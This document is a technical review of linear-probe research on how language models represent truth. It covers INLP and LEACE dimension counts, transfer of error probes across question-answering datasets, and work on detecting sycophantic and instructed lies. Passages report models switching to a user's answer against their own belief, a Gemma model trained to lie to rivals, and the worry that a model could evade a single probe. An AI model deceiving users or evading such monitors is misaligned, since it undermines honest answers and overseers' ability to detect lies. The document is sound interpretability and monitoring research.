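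If $a = 1$, the activation is $(S + N,\, N)$. It contains the same information, because subtracting the second number from the first recovers $S$. The best probe does exactly that, so its direction is proportional to $(1, -1)$. INLP removes this direction and keeps what lies along the perpendicular direction $(1, 1)$, which is proportional to

$$(S + N) + N = S + 2N$$

This still depends on $S$. A second probe has an AUROC of about 0.70, and only after its direction is also removed are both dimensions gone. The count is now two, although the label depends on one number.

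The groups' averages differ only in the first coordinate, along $(1, 0)$, but the probe uses $(1, -1)$ to cancel the noise from $N$. The first removal, along $(1, -1)$, therefore leaves part of the group difference behind. LEACE instead subtracts along $(1, 0)$, which turns $(S + N,\, N)$ into $(N, N)$ in one step.

Jin and colleagues use examples like this to separate quantities that people often call the dimension of a concept:

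| Quantity | Meaning | $a = 0$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient dimension | Fewest linear readings that contain everything the activation reveals about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum erasing rank | Fewest directions a linear edit must change to hide the label | 1 | 1 |
| Procedure count | Rounds until a particular procedure stops | 1 | 2 |

Other counting procedures have the same weakness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses partial least squares, which picks each component for its covariance with the label, and counts how many components help to classify correct answers. In the two-number example, one component is enough if $a = 0$, but if $a = 1$, the first component is $S + N$ and a second is needed to cancel the noise. Effective rank also depends on the coordinates. In the four-subdomain example, doubling the scale of the axis along $s$ reduces the effective rank from 2.3 to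 1.4, while the plain rank stays at 4.

The count can be off by much more than one. In another constructed case, the target depends on two of eight numbers. A version of INLP that removes one direction per round finds two directions in the original coordinates, but eight after each of 200 random changes of coordinates that stretch some axes at least three times as much as others.

Jin and colleagues also tried the video study's stopping rule on artificial data with 4,000 examples. With $a = 0$, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With $a = 1$, it ran for at least two rounds every time and averaged 5.75 rounds, with a cap of eight. A weak mixture, $a = 0.25$, made no difference, so the problem depends on how strongly the relevant and irrelevant numbers mix.

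They saw the same sensitivity in activations from V-JEPA2, a Meta video model, using a label for whether a hand touches an object. Before any removal, a probe had an AUROC of 0.822 in both the original and the stretched coordinates. After ten removals, the average AUROC was 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the stretched ones.

Small samples also inflate the count of directions. In artificial data with 1,024 dimensions and a label that depends on just one of them, Jin and colleagues estimated the mean difference from 100 examples and removed it. A new probe still reached an AUROC of 0.881. With 8,000 examples it reached 0.572, and when they removed the true direction instead, it reached 0.499. Many truth datasets have fewer examples than the model has dimensions, so a second successful probe may mean only that the researchers estimated the first direction badly.

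### Fixing the metric in advance

To fix this, Jin and colleagues choose a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, before removing any directions. They prove that changing the coordinates leaves the entire sequence of removals the same, as long as the metric, the probes and the probes' penalties change to match.

The covariance of the original activations can supply such a metric. Under this metric, two directions are perpendicular if their scores are uncorrelated. For $(S + N,\, N)$, the first removal again leaves $(N, N)$, and the count is one. In the eight-number example, the count is two every time.

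This makes the count consistent, but the count still doesn't test whether a concept is divided. With an exact covariance metric and a least-squares probe, each removal subtracts along the mean difference, as LEACE does. With enough data, the procedure therefore stops after one round for any label with two values, including the divided label that remained readable in both subdomains.

Jin and colleagues don't claim that covariance is the right metric for meaning, and they accept that researchers may have reasons to study a model's own coordinates. Steering a model requires working in them. But a network could often store its activations in different coordinates and produce the same output, if later layers undid the change. In language models, normalization steps between layers limit which changes are possible, so the original coordinates may not be entirely arbitrary.

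### What a count can still show

If a new probe can still predict the label on fresh examples after an edit, the edit has not removed all the information about the label. This is true whether the remaining signal comes from a second truth feature, a correlated topic or a badly estimated first direction. The test is useful to engineers who want to erase truth from a model's activations, and to those who worry that a model could evade a single probe.

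Comparing counts is reasonable when the activations, sample size, probe and stopping rule are the same. Even then, one label may have a higher count because it correlates with more irrelevant features. Controls help only in part. Removing random directions shows how much damage any removal does, and repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how many rounds chance alone would produce.

If steering a model by adding a vector changes its answers to new questions, that result holds even if the number of vectors has no deeper meaning. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction for singular and plural verbs, then showed that moving activations along it controls which form two language models produce. The same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

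To find out whether truth is one concept or several, researchers have to analyze its subdomains separately. They can remove the direction found in one subdomain and check what remains in another, as Ying and colleagues do in stages across several kinds of truth. They can also measure transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one subdomain works on another. A change of coordinates doesn't affect transfer if the probe is trained without a penalty on its weights and with enough examples to determine them, because the matching probe in the new coordinates gives every example the same score.

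## Probe transfer between question-answering tasks

Transfer tests have produced the best evidence that truthfulness is several concepts inside a language model. Two groups trained probes to detect a model's mistakes on one kind of question, and the probes often did little better than guessing on other kinds. But a third group trained a probe on dozens of datasets together, and it works fairly well on tasks it wasn't trained on.

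CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that error probes failed to transfer among three text-generation tasks. They suggested that each probe might have learned quirks of its own datasets, in which case training on many tasks could uncover a common signal, or that there might be no common signal.

### Correct answers and true statements

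Marks and Tegmark applied probes to statements that the model had not written, each labeled true or false. In most of the experiments here, the model instead answers a question in its own words, and a grader labels the answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model. For example, a model that names New Haven as the capital of Connecticut may not have learned that the capital is Hartford. In the models tested in that paper, activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did.

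An error probe can also score well by detecting how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of easy questions right and 30 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only which questions are easy would have an AUROC of 0.81. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checks for this directly and reports that activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

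### Errors on ten datasets

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested probe transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, film casts, mathematics, film reviews and pronoun puzzles. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

They let each model answer freely and read the activation at the end of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. In Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised the AUROC on trivia to 0.85, from 0.71 at the last token of the response. The AUROC was already 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so the probe is probably detecting question difficulty in part. But it also helped to pick correct answers from 30 responses to the same question, which a probe that detected only difficulty could not do.

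To test transfer, they chose the best layer and token for the test dataset, trained a probe there on another dataset, and scored it by its AUROC or 1 minus its AUROC, whichever was larger. A probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, therefore scores 0.7, although using it would require knowing that it was reversed. The rule also raises the average score of useless probes above 0.5. If their AUROCs vary by chance around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their average score is 0.54.

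Most transferred probes scored above 0.5, which looked like partial transfer. Orgad and colleagues then tested how well errors could be detected from the model's output alone, using the lowest logit within the exact answer as a measure of confidence. This measure had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia in Mistral 7B Instruct. Transferred probes rarely beat the measure, and those that did had mostly been transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many skill-specific mechanisms for truthfulness.

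That check shows that transferred probes have little practical advantage, but the probes may still detect something that isn't reflected in the logits. For example, if a probe and a confidence score each have an AUROC of 0.75 and their errors are independent, combining them gives 0.83. A better test is to add the probe to the confidence score and measure the gain. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this within single tasks. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations to an output baseline raised the AUROC by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. The same test on transferred probes would show whether anything besides confidence carries over.

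### How to read a transfer matrix

Researchers present these results as a transfer matrix, with a row and a column for each dataset. This matrix, from *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), covers BioMistral-7B's errors on medical questions. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions, and PubMedQA asks about research abstracts. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, artificial | PubMedQA, labeled |
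|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, artificial | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, labeled | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The diagonal shows each probe's score on the dataset it was trained on. The diagonal score in the same column is the baseline for judging a transfer, because errors are easier to detect in some datasets than in others. For example, the MedQA probe scores higher on artificial PubMedQA questions (0.77) than on its own dataset (0.66), but still far below a probe trained on those questions (0.95). Some papers put the training datasets in the columns, so the baseline is in the same row instead.

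Transfer can work better in one direction than the other. The probe trained on artificial PubMedQA questions scores only 0.47 on MedQA. Such asymmetry can arise when one dataset has a strong signal that the other lacks. Suppose right and wrong answers differ on average by (2, 0) in dataset A and by (2, 6) in dataset B, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. A mean-difference probe trained on A has an AUROC of 0.92 on both datasets. One trained on B is nearly perfect on B, but its AUROC on A is only 0.67 because it relies mostly on the second coordinate. Testing only the transfer from B to A would therefore underestimate what the datasets share.

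Probes may transfer less well from biology questions to general questions than the other way around. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used probes on individual neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B. A probe trained on BioASQ, a set of biology questions, had an AUROC of 0.969 there but only 0.626 and 0.646 on two datasets of general questions. A probe trained on the trivia dataset TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ.

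### Seven tasks and their directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues looked for a geometric reason why transfer fails. They used seven datasets:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which ask for general facts
- SQuAD, which asks about a supplied passage
- BioASQ
- SVAMP, which has simple arithmetic problems
- GSM8K, which has longer mathematical word problems

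Azizian and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used another language model to grade the answers. They trained logistic regression probes at the token that ends the answer or the one before it, either in the last layer or about three quarters of the way through the model. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen, and the other settings gave similar results.

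Probes transferred among the three general-fact datasets, but transferred poorly between those and the biology and mathematics datasets. The probes' directions showed a similar pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with a higher cosine similarity tended to lose less performance in transfer, and the correlation of 0.59 accounts for about 35 percent of the variation. Ying and colleagues later predicted transfer much better with a cosine similarity weighted by the data's covariance.

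Cosines just below 0.5 are too high for the directions to be called "orthogonal". In the simple model of shared and specific parts, when two mean difference vectors have a cosine of 0.5, the shared part makes up half of each vector's squared length. Unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of 0.1 or less.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. These probes detected errors about as well as the ordinary ones, so researchers can compare which of the activation's coordinates the probes for different datasets use. The coordinates overlapped by more than 30 percent between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but by less than 15 percent for most pairs. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the features are separate, because when two coordinates carry the same signal, a sparse probe can use just one of them, and small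 differences between datasets can determine which. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, the sets of neurons also overlapped only partly, yet all six transfers among three datasets beat guessing.

### Combining the seven tasks

If each probe had merely learned the quirks of one dataset, training on several should help. Azizian and colleagues tested this in four ways.

1. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than the seventh task's own probe in every case.
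2. They looked for the best weighted sum of the six other tasks' probes, using labeled examples from the seventh task to choose the weights. This also fell short of the task's own probe.
3. They trained one probe on all seven tasks. It did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and both did slightly worse than the separate probes on their own tasks.
4. They trained a set of 16 small neural networks on six tasks, with a mechanism that chooses between them for each input. On the seventh task, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six.

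The second test is the most direct evidence that a task's direction lies partly outside what the others provide. But a shared part could still exist. In the simple model, a mean-difference probe trained on $n$ other tasks keeps this fraction of the gap on a new task:

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{(S+C)(S+C/n)}}$$

$S$ and $C$ are again the squared lengths of the shared and specific parts. If the new task's own probe has a gap of 2 standard deviations, and so an AUROC of 0.92, the probe from the other tasks has these AUROCs:

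| Share of squared length in common | 1 other task | 6 other tasks | 41 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even if the tasks share half of the signal, the AUROC with six other tasks falls from 0.92 to 0.82. A drop therefore shows that some of the signal is specific to each task, and the size of the drop indicates how much.

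Azizian and colleagues take the third test as a further sign that the directions are perpendicular, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with one another when summed. But directions that point the same way reinforce one another, and if all seven probes were identical, their sum would work as well as each of them. If the directions were perpendicular and activations in each task varied equally along all seven, the sum would keep only $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 38 percent, of each gap, and an AUROC of 0.92 would fall to 0.70. The actual loss was slight, so either the directions overlap or activations in one task hardly vary along the directions that matter for the others.

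Poor transfer also makes it hard to choose a threshold for accepting answers on an unfamiliar task. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30 percent of wrong answers on such tasks. Probes with their default threshold accepted 34 percent of wrong answers on average, and in a fifth of cases they accepted 69 percent or more. A calibration method designed for new tasks cut the average to 9 percent, but it accepted only 24 percent of correct answers.

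### Training on 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, also trained probes on a mixture of tasks, but a much larger one. They grouped 49 datasets into 17 tasks, trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks, and tested on the eight datasets from the other three: short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. The probes' inputs were last-token activations from the attention heads that had done best on the training tasks.

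Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA in Llama 2 7B Chat. Its accuracy was 82 percent on TruthfulQA but 54 percent on eight other datasets. A mean-difference probe fell from 77 to 51 percent. When trained on 41 datasets, the logistic regression and mean-difference probes reached 69 and 70 percent on unseen tasks, compared with 65 percent from asking the model whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose with more training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. In Mistral 7B, the mean-difference probe reached 77 percent.

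They see this as support for a universal direction, but their results also show a task-specific part. Adding training examples from the test datasets raised the accuracy of logistic regression in Llama 2 7B Chat from 69 to 79 percent. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold is well placed, the gap between the two classes' average scores is about 62 percent as large for the probe trained without those examples as for the probe trained with them. In the simple model, the tasks would then share about 40 percent of the squared length. This is a rough estimate because it uses averages over very different datasets.

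### Why the results differ

The number of datasets probably explains only part of the disagreement. If the shared part is 40 percent, a probe trained on six tasks would keep 57 percent of the gap, compared with 62 percent for one trained on 41. Variety may matter more. Three of Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets ask for general facts, so a probe tested on GSM8K was trained on only one other mathematics dataset. The choice of test tasks matters too. Liu and colleagues held out three tasks, none of them in mathematics, where Azizian and colleagues found poor transfer.

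Liu and colleagues also used a different label. Their model read answers instead of writing its own. The correct answers came from the datasets, and the incorrect ones came either from the datasets or from other models, mostly GPT-4 Turbo. This task is closer to judging whether a statement is true. The incorrect answers may also share a style, and training a classifier on the wording alone could test for this. The sentence-completion datasets avoid that problem because they come with their own wrong endings, and the mean-difference probe still averaged 68 percent on them in Llama 2 7B Chat.

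Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on factual statements transfer to TriviaQA answers written by Llama-3.1-8B. Of these answers, 55 percent were correct. The best probe accepted 80 percent of all the answers, and 64 percent of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93 percent of the correct answers and 65 percent of the wrong ones. The direction for statement truth carries over to the model's own answers, but it misses most of the mistakes. Servedio et al. (2025) warn that results from artificial true and false statements may not hold for text that a model generates.

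One reason error probes transfer poorly between tasks could be that a model's mistakes have different causes. It may lack a fact when it answers a trivia question but get one step wrong in a calculation. A probe for errors could then need a separate direction for each kind of mistake, even if the model judged the truth of finished statements in a single way. Poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence that the model has several concepts of truth than that its errors have several causes.

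The choice of token is a less likely explanation, because Orgad and colleagues chose the best token for each test dataset and still saw little transfer. They did find a weaker signal at the end of the response, where Azizian and colleagues read, than at the exact answer. The kind of activation may matter more, since Liu and colleagues' probes were at least 3 percentage points more accurate on attention heads than on the output of whole layers. The best layer also varies between tasks, and Poulis and colleagues found a truth signal for arithmetic only in later layers. Azizian and colleagues tried two fairly late layers, so they probably didn't miss the signal by reading too early.

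The tasks may have the model's uncertainty in common. *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction would be if it came from each layer in turn. A probe on these measurements averaged an AUROC of 0.848 when transferred between four benchmarks, compared with 0.678 for Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe on activations. So a signal that predicts errors can transfer between tasks even when a probe trained directly on activations doesn't detect it.

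### What a failed transfer leaves open

A transfer test evaluates one probe, which may have missed a direction that exists. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible reasons a probe might fail to transfer: cues in the training labels, a probe that is too simple, and the lack of a common signal.

To keep probes from relying on an answer's length or style, researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether this verdict was correct. Each answer appeared equally often with a correct and an incorrect verdict, so the answer alone could not predict the label. In Gemma 2 2B, small neural networks trained this way on TriviaQA reached AUROCs of 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.65 on PopQA, two other sets of factual questions, compared with 0.65 and 0.54 for ordinary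 error probes. Across three small models, the probes trained on verdicts did better in five of six comparisons.

This result is promising but doesn't settle which reason is right. The two kinds of probe read different tokens, and Bhandari and colleagues note that a neural network could combine the added word with a surface cue. For example, if long answers are usually wrong, the network could learn to classify "False" as correct after a long answer and "True" as correct after a short one. All three datasets also test factual recall, and Azizian and colleagues had already found that probes transfer between factual-recall tasks.

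Probes can transfer badly between two tasks even when both tasks have the same mean difference vector. Suppose right answers differ from wrong ones by (2, 0) on average in both tasks. In the first task, each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so the best linear probe uses the direction (1, 0). In the second, the first coordinate has the same independent variation, but an irrelevant feature, such as answer length, also moves activations back and forth along (2, 1). The best probe there uses (1, -2), which cancels that feature.

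| Direction | AUROC on first task | AUROC on second task |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), best for the first task | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| (1, -2), best for the second task | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| (1, -1), a compromise | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The two best probes have a cosine of 0.45, which is in the range that Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. They used logistic regression probes, which also adapt to irrelevant variation. Their comparison would be easy to repeat with mean-difference vectors, and the result might differ, since in all three of Liu and colleagues' models the mean-difference probe did slightly or clearly better than logistic regression on unseen tasks.

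Too little training data can also make transfer work in only one direction. Bao and colleagues found that their probes trained on simple statements generally did better on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes had about 4,000 training examples, roughly one for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. A poor probe trained on exam questions would probably also transfer badly to simple statements, even though transfer in the other direction works.

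Mathematics remains the hardest case for a shared direction. The most useful next experiment would be to train a probe on a model's own answers from dozens of varied non-mathematical datasets, test it on mathematics at the exact answer token, and measure how much information it adds beyond the model's confidence. Good transfer would be difficult to explain without a common signal, and poor transfer would be much better evidence of separate signals than a failed transfer between two datasets.

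## Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

When a probe trained on one task fails on another, this shows only that the probe missed whatever the two tasks have in common. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues use this point to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that a model contains truth directions that vary in generality, from some that work on every kind of statement to others that work on only one. If so, the researchers who found a shared direction and those who found separate ones could both be right.

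They tested the idea mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying:

| Kind | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America is Steve Rogers | Captain America is Tony Stark |
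| Ethical | Calling a bad act wrong | Calling a bad act not wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps its own answer | The model switches to the user's answer |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, when the user asked for dishonesty | A true statement, after the same request |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or swap in a wrong name. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing collection of moral judgments.

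To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without hints and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with an invented biography, such as a Stanford physics professor's, and had the user name an answer. The model gave up its own answer for the user's 8.5 percent of the time. Each of these lies is paired with an honest response to the same question and biography, where the user names the answer the model already favored. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting agreement.

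The expectation-inverted cases start with the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement breaks this request, so Ying and colleagues count it as a lie. This unusual use of "lie" affects what the results mean.

### Transfer among the seven kinds

Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical truth. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying.

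Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe reached 0.60 on definitional truth. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it ranked most pairs backwards. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe.

Based on these numbers, sycophantic lies would have a little in common with the other kinds in the simple model of shared and specific parts. In a later comparison of the same language model, probes trained on the first four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophancy. This corresponds to a gap of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, so the shared part would be at most about a fifth of the squared length.

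Some of the contrast may come from the choice of probe and data. Ying and colleagues picked the layer and probe type that transferred best among the kinds of truth, which favors those kinds over the lies. The sycophancy examples also differ in format, because the model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter instead of stating a fact. Training a probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions, with no user opinion, would show how much of the failure comes from this format.

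Difficulty may matter too. Poulis and colleagues point out that Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth while keeping the difficulty similar. Good transfer among the five kinds therefore doesn't imply good transfer to statements that take several steps to check.

### Literal truth or the expected answer

The true statement is the expected one when a user asks for a fact, but the false statement is expected when a user asks for dishonesty. A probe trained only on ordinary facts could learn either literal truth or expectedness, and researchers could not tell which from the training labels.

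The expectation-inverted examples separate literal truth from expectedness. A probe that tracked only literal truth would get an AUROC of 0 on them, because Ying and colleagues label the false statements honest, while one that tracked only expectedness would get 1. The actual score of about 0.55 matches neither, so the truth probes may have learned a mixture of the two whose effects nearly cancel. In the opposite direction, the score of 0.28 is closer to what literal truth with reversed labels would produce. Probes fail on negated statements in a similar way.

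*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on those trials are the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

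In a Gemma-2-9B model that had been rewarded in training for lying to rivals, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score was not evidence that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labeled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

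von Klinski and colleagues found a related confusion in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct itself. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with an incorrect answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe trained on true and false statements in chat format had an AUROC of 0.105 on such examples. It usually ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the right answer that broke it.

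They solved this by adding questions for which the system prompt required a wrong answer, and labeling the replies by whether they were literally true. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test. Ying and colleagues used the opposite labels for requested falsehoods, yet their pooled probe also worked. The two groups used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that a linear probe can fit either definition of honesty in the same model. A probe's good performance therefore doesn't show that the model itself uses that definition.

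### A cosine weighted by the data's variance

Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others don't. Ordinary cosine similarity explains this poorly, because it was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

The trouble is that it counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations vary mostly along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly along a direction in which the data barely move, and the difference will hardly affect any example's score. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting the comparison with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

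$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the probe from the training domain and $w_B$ is the probe from the test domain. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples.

Take the probes (1, 5) and (1, -5), and let the data have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is -24/26, or -0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is

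$$\frac{100-25\times0.01}{100+25\times0.01}=0.995$$

The two probes therefore rank the examples almost identically.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosines explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosines. This weakens arguments that use low cosines between probes as evidence for separate truth concepts, including part of the argument by Azizian and colleagues.

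The close fit is less surprising than it looks. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why it occurs. Suppose the two classes are equally large and the transferred probe's scores follow a bell curve in each. If the test domain's own probe separates its classes extremely well, the weighted cosine approaches

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

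where $s$ is the transferred probe's gap in standard deviations. This is also the formula for the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels. As $s$ grows, the cosine and the AUROC level off in similar ways, so one plotted against the other is nearly a straight line:

| Gap $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
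| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

The condition of extreme separation holds on the data used to calculate the cosine. The test domains' own probes can separate the classes in that data by 88 to 478 standard deviations, probably because the activations have more dimensions than most of these datasets have examples. Because these probes' scores are almost copies of the labels, the weighted cosine measures how well the transferred probe does on one half of the test domain, and then predicts its performance on the other half.

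It can explain transfer to a known subdomain but cannot predict transfer to an unseen one, because it needs that subdomain's activations and labels. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this in the later paper and suggest finding the test domain's direction without labels, which would still require examples from the domain.

The later paper also extended the result to other layers, two smaller models, gender classification and general language tasks, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in each case. The $R^2$ fell to 0.79 when mean difference vectors replaced the logistic regression probes, so comparisons of steering vectors may be less precise.

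### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, and 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. These figures correspond to a gap between honest and sycophantic answers of 0.91 standard deviations before post-training, and 0.43 and 0.32 afterwards. The gap shrank by at least half, but it was already too small for reliable detection in the base models.

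Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood. Three pairs of Llama models support this, and the base models also did better across layers. But in two pairs of Qwen models, the probe directions moved apart only when the penalty on the probe's weights was 10,000 times as strong, so the size of the effect depends on how the probe is trained.

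Post-training doesn't seem to change how models represent factual truth very much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The mean difference between the models' internal activations on true and false factual statements pointed in a very similar direction before and after post-training, and a truth vector from the base model could steer the post-trained one. The direction for refusal changed much more.

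Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) complicates that explanation, because it found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B already has the mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Post-training strengthened the components that carry a stated opinion but barely changed how the model retrieves answers. A stronger opinion signal could make a factual probe transfer worse without any change in how the model represents truth.

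The behavior may also be more than one thing. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), base models already defer to credible sources, but the tendency to give up an answer when a user pushes back in conversation comes from post-training. In Ying and colleagues' data, users state their credentials and their answer before the model replies, so the data mostly test the deference that base models already have. Post-training also made models hold their answers more firmly, so in a single exchange it can reduce the number of changed answers even if the model gives the user's opinion more weight.

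### What a working pooled probe proves

The pooled probe is the main evidence that sycophantic lies share a direction with the other kinds. Ying and colleagues argue that its success confirms that general truth directions exist, which the single-domain probes had failed to find. This is correct if "general" only means that one direction classifies examples in every domain, but it doesn't follow that the domains have anything in common.

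Suppose that activations in subdomain 1 vary only along a direction $u_1$, where true and false examples are 4 standard deviations apart, and that activations in subdomain 2 vary only along a perpendicular direction $u_2$, with the same gap. A pooled probe scores every example along $u_1+u_2$. Position along $u_2$ is constant in subdomain 1, so the score there depends only on position along $u_1$, and the reverse holds in subdomain 2. The pooled probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.998 in both subdomains, the same as each subdomain's own probe, even though the subdomains share no truth direction.

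In the earlier example of cities and sycophancy, both signals fluctuated in both subdomains, so each additional signal added noise to the sum. If each signal varies only in its own subdomain, the others add no noise there, and the sum works for any number of subdomains. Real activations probably lie between these cases. A pooled probe that does as well as the separate probes is therefore weak evidence of a single concept, even when it covers many domains.

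The expectation-inverted examples make a single signal for literal truth especially unlikely. The pooled probe must score true statements above false ones after an ordinary request and below them after a request for dishonesty. A linear probe can't do this with only a feature for literal truth and a feature for the type of request. It needs something else, such as a feature for whether the statement fits the request, or two truth signals, one that varies only after ordinary requests and one that varies only after requests for dishonesty.

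To explain why their general direction fails to steer the model, Ying and colleagues suggest that probes may find universal directions "as superpositions of domain-specific ones", meaning sums like $u_1+u_2$. They add that such directions would still be useful for monitoring. However, such a sum covers only the domains in the training data.

Transfer does not have this weakness. In the two-direction example, a probe for $u_1$ gives every example in subdomain 2 the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. The transfer among the five kinds of truth therefore shows that those datasets share some signal. That signal need not be truth. Gemini wrote four of the datasets from similar instructions, and words such as "not" or "never" could distinguish the false statements in all four. The ethical examples are a useful check because the assistant has the same two possible replies to every action. Whether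 a reply is true depends on the action, so its wording alone should reveal little about whether it is true.

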